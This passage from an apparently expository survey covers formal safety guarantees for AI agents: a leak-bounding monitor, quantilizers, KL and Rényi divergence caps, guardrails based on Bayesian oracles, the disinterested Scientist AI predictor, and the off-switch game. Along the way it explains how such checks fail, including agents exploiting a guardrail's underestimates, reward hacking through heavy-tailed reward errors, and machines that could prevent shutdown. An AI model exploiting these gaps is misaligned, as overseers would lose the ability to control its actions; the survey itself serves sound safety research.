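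If these events were independent, the chance of a leak through the first file would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the total would be 9% + 20% − 1.8%, or 27.2%. But the tool might fail on the kind of material in the first file. Without independence, the chance that two events both happen can be as high as the smaller of their probabilities, here 10%. The chance that at least one of two events happens can be as high as the sum of their probabilities, here 10% + 20%, or 30%. A monitor that blocks actions with a 30% or higher chance of a leak would stop this email if it used the 30% bound, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

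For longer tasks, the monitor needs the highest probability of a violation under any pattern of dependence that fits the known limits. An exact search must consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair. Their constraints on pairs allow every possible pattern of dependence, but also some impossible ones. The maximum over this larger set can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, so the bound is sound if the inputs are correct.

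The limits on tool failures come from labelled trials and the Clopper–Pearson method, so each can be wrong. With ten tools and a 95% limit for each, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten limits are correct. Each limit would need 99.5% confidence to guarantee 95% overall.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their monitor on 197 recorded command-line tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent tasks from ATBench. They generated the probabilities for the classifiers and redaction tools at random, and left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules. They counted an action as unsafe if the exact worst-case calculation exceeded the policy's limit. The tests therefore measure how closely the monitor's faster calculation matches the exact one, but not how often leaks actually occur.

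The monitor blocked every unsafe action, as its proof requires. At least 98% of the actions it blocked were unsafe, and it took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per task. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the unsafe actions on Intercode. Much of that gap arose because the simulation drew each probability at random from between its lower and upper limits, not because it assumed independence. When it used the upper limits, it caught 83% to 96%.

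Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If two files each have a 20% chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential is 36% if they are independent but 20% if they are always confidential together. In a version of the Intercode tests with positively correlated input files and a policy limit of 20%, about 39% of the actions that the simulation blocked were safe. The new monitor could use the known correlation, and fewer than 2% of its blocks were unnecessary.

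The monitor's bound also rests on the strong assumption that attackers cannot influence whether a tool fails, although they may know the policy and the tools' failure rates and may feed the agent malicious instructions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues argue that this assumption could hold if the tools receive only trusted inputs or resist manipulation, but they leave checking it outside the scope of their work. It would be hard to defend for the payments assistant, because fraudsters write some of the emails its classifiers read. A classifier that misses 1% of forged invoices in testing might miss every copy of a new design, but the monitor would still use 1% in its calculation.

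Long tasks are difficult even without an attacker. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of causing a violation, the worst-case bound on the chance of at least one violation is 100%, compared with 63% if the steps are independent. The monitor would then have to block the action or ask the user, unless the developer knew enough about how the failures were related to tighten the bound. Someone must also describe in advance how each tool handles confidential data. This is easy for a command that copies a file but much harder for an agent that writes and runs its own scripts.

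## Limiting how far a system departs from trusted behaviour

Most of the methods described so far need a person or a program to recognise harm. A developer can avoid this by starting from a base policy, a way of choosing actions that people already trust to cause harm only rarely, and limiting how far the assistant may depart from it. For the payments assistant, the base policy might be the habits of careful bookkeepers, who seldom cause disasters with a client's money, including ones nobody would think to list. An assistant that only copied them would be about as safe, but no better at the job.

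### The quantilizer

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do better than copying the base policy. Her "quantilizer" ranks the base policy's actions by their estimated usefulness. It keeps the best ones, up to a fraction *q* of the base policy's total probability, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose it. With *q* = 0.01, the assistant acts as a bookkeeper would on one of their best 1% of occasions. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as *q* approaches zero it picks whichever of the base policy's actions looks most useful.

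Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the base policy takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q* under the base policy, so dividing each one's probability by *q* makes the total 1. The quantilizer never takes the other actions, and an action on the boundary gets only part of its share. Therefore *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* causes, and is never negative, then

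Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. If bookkeepers make a disastrous payment one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

The proof doesn't depend on what *c* measures, so the bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds the developer never considered. It also holds however bad the usefulness estimates are, even if they rank the most disastrous actions highest.

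Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves higher estimated usefulness. A rule that gave some action *a* a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q* would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action, so the best rule gives the most useful actions as much probability as this limit allows. Some compromises between usefulness and resemblance to human behaviour lack this guarantee. As *when to use quantilization* points out, an agent that maximises a weighted mix of the two tends to settle on one fixed action, with no limit on how harmful that action might be.

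A simple approximation is to draw 100 proposals from the base policy and carry out the one that ranks highest. That proposal can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is. By the union bound, the chance of harm is therefore at most 100 times the base rate, the same limit as for *q* = 0.01.

### Repeated decisions

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 payments and quantilizes each one with *q* = 0.01. Under the base policy, each payment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, regardless of earlier payments. Quantilizing then raises the expected number of disasters from 0.001 to at most 0.1. The increase is still at most 100-fold because each disaster comes from a single action.

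A quantilizer can increase the probability of harm by more when the harm takes several actions, because the factors for each action multiply. Emptying an account might take three steps: raising the payment limit, adding a new payee and sending the balance. If a bookkeeper would take each step 1% of the time, all three would happen one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could take every step with certainty. In general, the probability of a particular sequence of *T* actions can rise by a factor of up to (1/*q*)^*T*.

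The developer can avoid this by applying the rule once, to complete plans for a month of payments. The factor is then 100 for the whole month, but the assistant has much less room to improve on the bookkeepers. Its choice is only about as selective as picking the best of 100 months of payments that a bookkeeper might have made. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results, lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the quantilizer's main weaknesses.

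### Limits on average divergence

Developers of language models often use a looser limit when they train with reinforcement learning. They measure how far the trained model has moved from a base model, usually the same model before this stage of training, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P*‖*B*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*B*(*x*)).

Here *P*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) are the probabilities of response *x* under the trained model and the base model. The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become, and the sum averages this over the trained model's responses. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero only if the two models behave identically. Developers usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, but a fixed cap is easier to compare with a quantilizer.

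Suppose a harmful event has probability *p* under the base model, and training raises it to *a*. The way to do this with the least divergence is to multiply the probability of every harmful response by *a*/*p* and shrink all the others by a common factor. The divergence is then

*a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in a million and a cap of 1 nat, solving for *a* gives about 9.5%, which makes harmful responses about 95,000 times as likely. The logarithm of 95,000 is about 11.5, but it has a weight of only 9.5% in the average, so it contributes about 1.09 nats. The other responses contribute about −0.09, bringing the total to 1 nat.

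A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*e* (about 0.37) also stays within 1 nat, because it makes no action more than *e* times as likely, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. But its limit applies to each action separately, so the harmful event's probability is at most *e* times one in a million, or 2.7 in a million. The KL cap limits only the average, so a model can stay within it by behaving normally about 90% of the time and causing the harmful event the other 10%.

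| Cap on divergence | Highest probability under a KL cap | Highest probability for a quantilizer with *q* = *e*^(−cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 2.2% |

These are worst cases. Training would approach them only if it rewarded the harmful event, which can happen when the reward contains errors.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

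Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while their KL divergence from the base model stays close to zero. If true value is not heavy-tailed, these policies are no more valuable than the base model.

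Suppose, for example, that the share of the base model's responses with a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. If *t* is 1,000, a policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 10 or more and diverges from the base model by 0.15 nats. If *t* is a million, giving them once in 100,000 responses produces a similar gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the share instead fell exponentially, as *e*^(−*t*), both policies would diverge from the base model by about 10 nats.

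This is mainly a loss of usefulness, because such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time. The policy becomes dangerous if the few responses with enormous rewards are also extremely harmful.

Quantilizers can lose their usefulness in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimiser that accepts only responses with reward above a very high threshold, which is nearly what a quantilizer with a tiny *q* does. If the errors in the reward are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted responses falls back to the base model's. The 1/*q* bound on harm still holds, but the user accepts extra risk with no gain in average true value.

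To test how heavy the tails are in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. Most of the results looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an unusually high reward. A policy that used the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would diverge by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light tails guarantee good results only if errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. Developers can also cap the reward, but a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

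Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order *α*:

*D*_*α*(*P*‖*B*) = (1/(*α* − 1)) ln Σ *P*(*x*)^*α* / *B*(*x*)^(*α*−1).

As its order *α* approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to responses that have become much more likely, and at infinite order only the largest increase counts, which is what a quantilizer caps. For the one-in-a-million event, a cap of 1 nat at order 2 limits the probability to about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi cap keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the reward closer to a trusted measure of quality than KL did. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement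 Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for KL-limited learning from imperfect rewards, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

Prinster and colleagues directly cap how much each action's probability can increase. They start with a safe policy and a more ambitious one, clip the ratio between their probabilities, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Calibration data determine how high the cap can be without exceeding a chosen level of risk, and if no cap qualifies, the system keeps the safe policy. This can allow far more freedom than the worst-case factor of 1/*q*, but someone must again define and measure harm.

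Some developers have dropped the KL limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without one. It calls the limit a "last-resort hedge" because the limit restricts the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked fairly well, but that adding "reference resets", which periodically replace the base model with the current one, sometimes worked better. Resets undermine any guarantee tied to the original base model. Even if a strict cap kept any response from becoming more than 100 times as likely between resets, two resets would allow three such increases, for a total factor of a million.

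### Base policies learned by imitation

Nobody can write down the probability of each action a bookkeeper might take, so in practice the base policy is a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to such an imitator doesn't mean staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose bookkeepers never pay strangers, but the imitator does so one time in 1,000. An assistant that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the bookkeepers, because it sometimes does what they never do.

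The imitator is least reliable in new situations. If it has never seen bookkeepers deal with a bank whose website has changed language, it can't rule out that they would behave differently there. A careful predictor therefore gives some probability to many behaviours that bookkeepers would never show, especially simple ones such as "do whatever earns the most reward", which reinforcement learning can amplify.

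Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. Once something simple but unprecedented has happened, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly in total from the imitator. The length of a short computer program limits this divergence, however long the policy runs and however safely the imitated people behaved. More training data helps only by making the events that remain unprecedented more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

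They tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The unmodified model both played the student and served as the base policy. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone quiet, the base model predicted more silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the base model's teaching better than this agent's in 88.7% of comparisons. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent partly adopted the same behaviour.

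The experiment shows that a developer should limit the total divergence over a whole conversation. Even a small average of 0.08 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 256 tokens, which is enough to raise an event's probability from one in 100 million to certainty. However, silence is a mild failure, and the agents came from only a few training runs. The experiment also doesn't show that reward-seeking behaviour is itself simple enough to exploit in this way.

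A quantilizer that uses a learned imitator has a similar problem, because its bound is a multiple of the imitator's rate of harm. If the imitator pays strangers one time in 1,000 in some unfamiliar situation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could pay them up to 10% of the time, even though bookkeepers never would.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator. It keeps several models of the bookkeeper that fit the evidence well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Say three models give "pay now" probabilities of 90%, 60% and 0%, and give "hold the invoice" 10%, 40% and 100%. The imitator pays with probability 0 and holds with probability 10%. It uses the remaining 90% to ask a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the bookkeeper would, so any limit on divergence from the imitator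 also limits divergence from the bookkeeper. (A related method applies the same kind of caution to hypotheses about the world.)

In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. But the exact method would take far too much computation, and nobody has a practical version with the same guarantee. Cohen and colleagues mention training a group of models as a substitute. They are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might omit the possibility that matters.

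### The cost in usefulness

Limiting how far a system can depart from human behaviour also limits how much it can improve on that behaviour. If bookkeepers handle a routine bill the same way 99.9% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 must do the same at least 90% of the time, because all the alternatives together can fill at most a tenth of the top 1%. A quantilizer gains most where people's behaviour varies a lot and the best of it is much better than the average.

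*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formula for the trade-off. If the base policy's actions cause an average loss of *k* that the usefulness estimate leaves out, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its estimated usefulness minus *k*/*q*. With a hidden loss of 1p per payment and *q* = 0.01, the deduction is £1, so the quantilizer is certain to beat plain imitation only if its choices are estimated to be about £1 better per payment.

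Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a robot earned points for leaning forward when it was supposed to hop forward, and the agent trained to maximise its score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than score-maximising agents in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

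The guarantee also doesn't count hidden benefits. If bookkeepers' investments often lose a lot of money but gain even more, their expected harm is already high when the gains are left out, and a bound of 100 times that harm is useless. Carey proves that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

### Finding a safe base policy

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base policy would come from and how anyone would choose *q*. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

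Limiting a quantilizer's rate of disaster by testing its base policy takes more trials than testing the quantilizer itself. Three million clean trials would limit the base policy's rate to one in a million, but this would support a limit of only one in 10,000 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Testing that quantilizer directly would support the same limit after 30,000 clean trials. The bound is more useful when people have already used the base policy for years, or when the base policy's harm is easier to observe than the new system's. The developer can also retrain the part that estimates usefulness every month without repeating the tests, as long as the base policy stays the same.

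A low average rate of harm, like a clean test record, gives little protection against attackers who choose their inputs. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an excellent forged invoice, and one bookkeeper in 100 would pay it. Bookkeepers would then pay such an invoice in one email in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is guaranteed to do so at most 100 times as often, or in one email in 10,000, so it stays within its guaranteed limit even if it pays every such invoice.

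Mixing several models is risky when a developer doesn't know which are safe, because a single bad model can add harmful responses to the mixture. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead presents an algorithm that draws samples efficiently, can decline to answer, and has a risk comparable to that of the safest models in the group. One way to picture the idea is to give each response the median of the probabilities that the models assign to it. If three of five models assign zero probability to paying a stranger, the median is zero. The safe models must overlap in the responses they would produce, or the system will decline too often to be useful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task by tracking failed attempts. Neither version helps if most of the models accept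 the same forged invoice.

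## Blocking actions by a cautious estimate of harm

A cap on departures from a base policy is only useful if people already have a policy they trust. Another design lets the assistant propose any action, and a separate predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause harm. A program called a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The surrounding software allows the patch only if the predictor's forecasts fall within thresholds that people set beforehand. A guardrail for the payments assistant would check each payment just before the money left the account.

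Each check covers one action in one situation, so nobody has to show that the assistant behaves well in general. But the guarantee depends on the predictor, which may be wrong about the world.

### The worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) deal with this uncertainty by keeping many theories of the world at once. Each theory gives a probability to everything the system might observe and a probability of harm to every action. Each theory also starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, producing the posterior weights.

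Suppose an invoice arrives from a new supplier, and three theories remain: that the supplier is honest, that it sometimes bills for work it hasn't done, and that a fraudster controls its email account.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance that paying causes harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest supplier | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Careless billing | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Stolen account | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

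The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.0114. A guardrail with a limit of 0.02 would allow the payment if it used this average. But if the supplier bills carelessly, the true chance is 0.05, more than twice the limit.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The others can outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than the right member's. Some theories are too implausible to consider, so the guardrail uses the highest chance of harm among the plausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.

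In the example, the second theory has 9.1% of the combined weight of the first two, and the third has 1% of the total. The choice of *α* therefore determines the result:

| *α* | Plausible theories | Highest chance of harm | Limit of 2% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first | 0.1% | allow | allow |
| 0.05 | first and second | 5% | block | allow |
| 0.005 | all three | 60% | block | block |

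Lowering *α* widens the set, which can only raise the estimate. This better protects the user if an unlikely theory is true, but it also makes an honest supplier more likely to go unpaid.

### Independent and dependent data

The simpler of the two main results assumes the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The weight on the true theory then approaches 1 if its prior weight was above zero. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and chance of harm, here the stolen account, and uses that theory's chance of harm. Once the true theory has the greatest weight, any theory with a larger product must predict a higher chance of harm, so the estimate is never too low. But the result doesn't establish how much data this takes, and nobody can tell from the weights whether the theory with the greatest weight is the true one.

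An assistant's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For example, paying one invoice may bring more from the same supplier. The result for dependent data relies on the fact that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. Let *w* be its current weight, *p*(*z*) the probability it gives to the next observation *z*, and *m*(*z*) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give. Bayes' rule turns 1/*w* into

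(1/*w*) × *m*(*z*)/*p*(*z*).

Since *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*), the expected new value is at most (1/*w*) × Σ *m*(*z*), which is 1/*w*. The quantity 1/*w* therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favor the gambler. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*, so with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's weight never falls below *δ* times its prior weight.

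If *α* is smaller than *δ* times that prior weight, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The highest chance of harm under any theory in the set is then at least the true chance. This result doesn't require a long run of observations first, unlike the one for independent data.

If the three theories started with equal prior weights, 95% confidence would require *α* to be below 1/60. An *α* just under 1/60 excludes the stolen-account theory and gives a bound of 5%. 99% confidence would require *α* to be below 1/300, which includes that theory and raises the bound to 60%.

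### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated "bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten features that could be present or absent, and a hidden rule determined which features increased the reward. There were 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start, so a computer could calculate the weights exactly. The agent made up to 25 choices per run, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the run ended. The agent favoured high rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety.

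The researchers ran 10,000 simulations. The cautious guardrail blocked little when *α* was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When *α* was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and reward was low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule designed for independent data was about as restrictive as the cautious guardrail with a low *α*.

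The theorem applies only at the restrictive end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely rules, 95% confidence requires *α* to be below about 0.00005. For larger values of *α*, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large *α* usually underestimated the danger.

### A true theory with no prior weight

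If the true theory has no prior weight, no amount of data can give it any. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a process like tossing a fair coin. If only two theories have prior weight, one in which heads comes up 60% of the time and one in which it comes up 40% of the time, the system will become almost certain of one, then of the other, over and over, without ever settling.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the forum LessWrong, argues that this condition makes the guarantee circular. To check the condition, a developer would have to show that some theory in the set describes the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

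A developer could respond by including many more theories, perhaps every theory that a computer program can express. But the prior weights must still add up to 1, so most theories get very little. If the true theory's prior weight were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 95% confidence would require *α* to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². With *α* that small, so many theories could count as plausible that at least one would probably predict disaster for almost any payment. The developer also has to guess how small *α* needs to be, because they don't know which theory is true.

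### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The bound also assumes a predictor that calculates the weights correctly and reports the result honestly. In a LessWrong post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining such a predictor is the hard part.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor that does not use its answers to shape events. The method is part of "Scientist AI", a design from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. If a trusted predictor announces that a supplier will probably go bankrupt, customers may cancel their orders and bankrupt it. A reassuring forecast might have kept the supplier in business, so either forecast could have come true. Rewarding forecasts for turning out right could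 therefore train the predictor to choose forecasts that make the world easier to predict. The predictor might also learn to understate the danger of actions that make the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on a fixed set of data to match the honest posterior probabilities. No reward, update or choice between versions may depend on what happens after anyone uses its answers. Developers can add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including what would happen if it gave a certain answer. When several forecasts would each come true if given, separate software chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit.

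The data also separate facts from claims. If a supplier emails that a bill is overdue, the data record that the supplier claimed this, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The predictor is meant to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without learning to imitate it.

Formally, swapping the labels of equally likely futures must change nothing about this kind of training except the labels. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's forecasts influence which way it moves. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor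 will make asymmetric errors.

### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if, under the honest posterior probabilities, using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a second limit, compared with never answering.

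The theorem groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have their random starting weights. Let *C* be a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at any given step of training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

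If at most one predictor in a billion within each band is dangerous, and training raises that share at most 1,000-fold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the strength of the guarantee depends mainly on whether *C* and *R* are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They present the calculation as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that *C* should be small too, because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

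*R* may be much larger than the chatbot example suggests, because a single defect could cause all 10,000 mistakes. The guardrail acts on the difference between two predictions. If the predictor ignored whether the chatbot had sent a reply, the two predictions would be the same and the guardrail would approve every reply. Coordinated mistakes are therefore not necessarily rare when the predictor supervises another system that may itself be harmful. The paper leaves the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work.

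### The assumptions and their evidence

The full argument for the disinterested predictor depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data so that honest answers would lead to harm.
- The software that prepares the data correctly separates facts from claims. The paper gives requirements for this software but no finished algorithm.
- Only the honest posterior minimises the training objective, and training includes enough questions about harm.
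- Training receives no signal from the consequences of the predictor's answers.
- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not make them much more common.
- The honest posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use.
- The predictor understands questions as people intend them and comes close to the posterior on the questions it meets in use. This supports the claim that it is accurate.

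Bengio and colleagues report no tests of these assumptions on trained models. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors in narrow bands of loss. Such a search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that dangerous predictors make up less than one in a billion of a band would take about three billion samples with none found. Testers could hardly sample the most important bands by drawing weights at random, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained predictor's.

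A simpler result doesn't depend on the claims about *C* and *R*. If enough computation brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the honest posterior, and the posterior is safe when the guardrail is applied, the trained system becomes safe in the limit. The result doesn't establish how much computation is enough.

Even an honest posterior may miss a danger that the data don't reveal. The 2026 guardrail also averages over theories, whereas the 2024 one used the worst plausible theory. In the supplier example, the 2026 guardrail would give the stolen-account theory only its 1% weight.

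### Approximate predictions

Developers can't compute exact weights for any realistic set of theories, so they would have to train a neural network to estimate them. A cautious guardrail must also search for the worst plausible theory before each action, and if the search misses that theory, the estimate of harm may be too low. As with other imperfect risk scores, a stricter limit can allow for these errors if developers can bound them.

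Such a bound is hard to justify when an agent chooses the questions. The 2026 paper assumes that large errors become rare among the questions asked in use. But an agent trained to get its proposals approved may learn to find the rare actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI screening prompts for a more powerful agent cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. This is a serious problem for a general assistant, but a payment guardrail can check the payee, amount and account records without recognising every harmful prompt. The paper also argues that if the Scientist AI is as capable as the agent, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent. This argument is less convincing, because judging a plan is a different task from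 devising one.

### What counts as harm

Both papers treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave people to define it. The predictor can use several readings of a requirement such as "the user must not lose money unfairly", just as it uses several theories of the world. The cautious rule then allows or blocks the payment according to the strictest plausible reading.

More data won't always show which theory of harm is right. Suppose one theory defines harm as an unauthorised payment, and another defines it as an unauthorised payment that appears in the bank's records. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. If someone tampers with the records, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a small enough *α* will probably keep both theories in the plausible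 set until the tampering occurs. The guardrail could therefore block the first attempt, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

### Small harms and excessive blocking

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total harm. In the bandit experiment, even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed frequent explosions when its limit was 10%, since 25 actions at that level of risk would cause at least one explosion about 93% of the time. The log-odds rule has the same weakness. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a developer must separately show how small increases combine, and suggest giving the system a total risk budget.

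Such a budget can make the limit on each action very strict. A limit of one in 100,000 per payment is enough for the 1% guarantee. Under that limit, the guardrail would block the new supplier's invoice even if it assigned a 100% probability to the theory that the supplier is honest, because the chance of harm under that theory is still one in 1,000.

Excessive blocking may not correct itself. Suppose a plausible theory predicts that payments to new suppliers usually end in fraud. If the guardrail blocks all such payments, the assistant never sees the honest transactions that would count against the theory. The 2024 paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate safe actions, so the user could occasionally approve a payment to a new supplier and let the system observe the result.

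Blocking an action can also cause harm. The 2026 theorem measures how much risk a system adds compared with never answering, which is a suitable baseline only if doing nothing is safe. If an electricity bill is due, for example, the guardrail would have to compare the risk of paying it with the risk of leaving it unpaid.

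## Making honesty and obedience a system's best choice

An agent trained to get its proposals approved may learn to exploit a guardrail's mistakes. A developer can try to remove this incentive with incentive-compatible rules, which make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice. Economists who analyse such rules say an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, whether or not the agent feels anything.

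### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a machine that can stop a person from switching it off. Its objective is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know whether a particular action would help or harm them. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the payments assistant finds an unfamiliar invoice. With probability 0.6 the invoice is genuine and paying it is worth +10 to the user. With probability 0.4 it is forged and paying it is worth −20. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant asks a user who can tell whether the invoice is genuine, the user approves the payment only if it is, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average.

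Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, even if the machine is almost sure it will be good. The benefit comes entirely from what the person knows. If the user approved half of all invoices at random, asking would be worth −1, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off.

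### Human error

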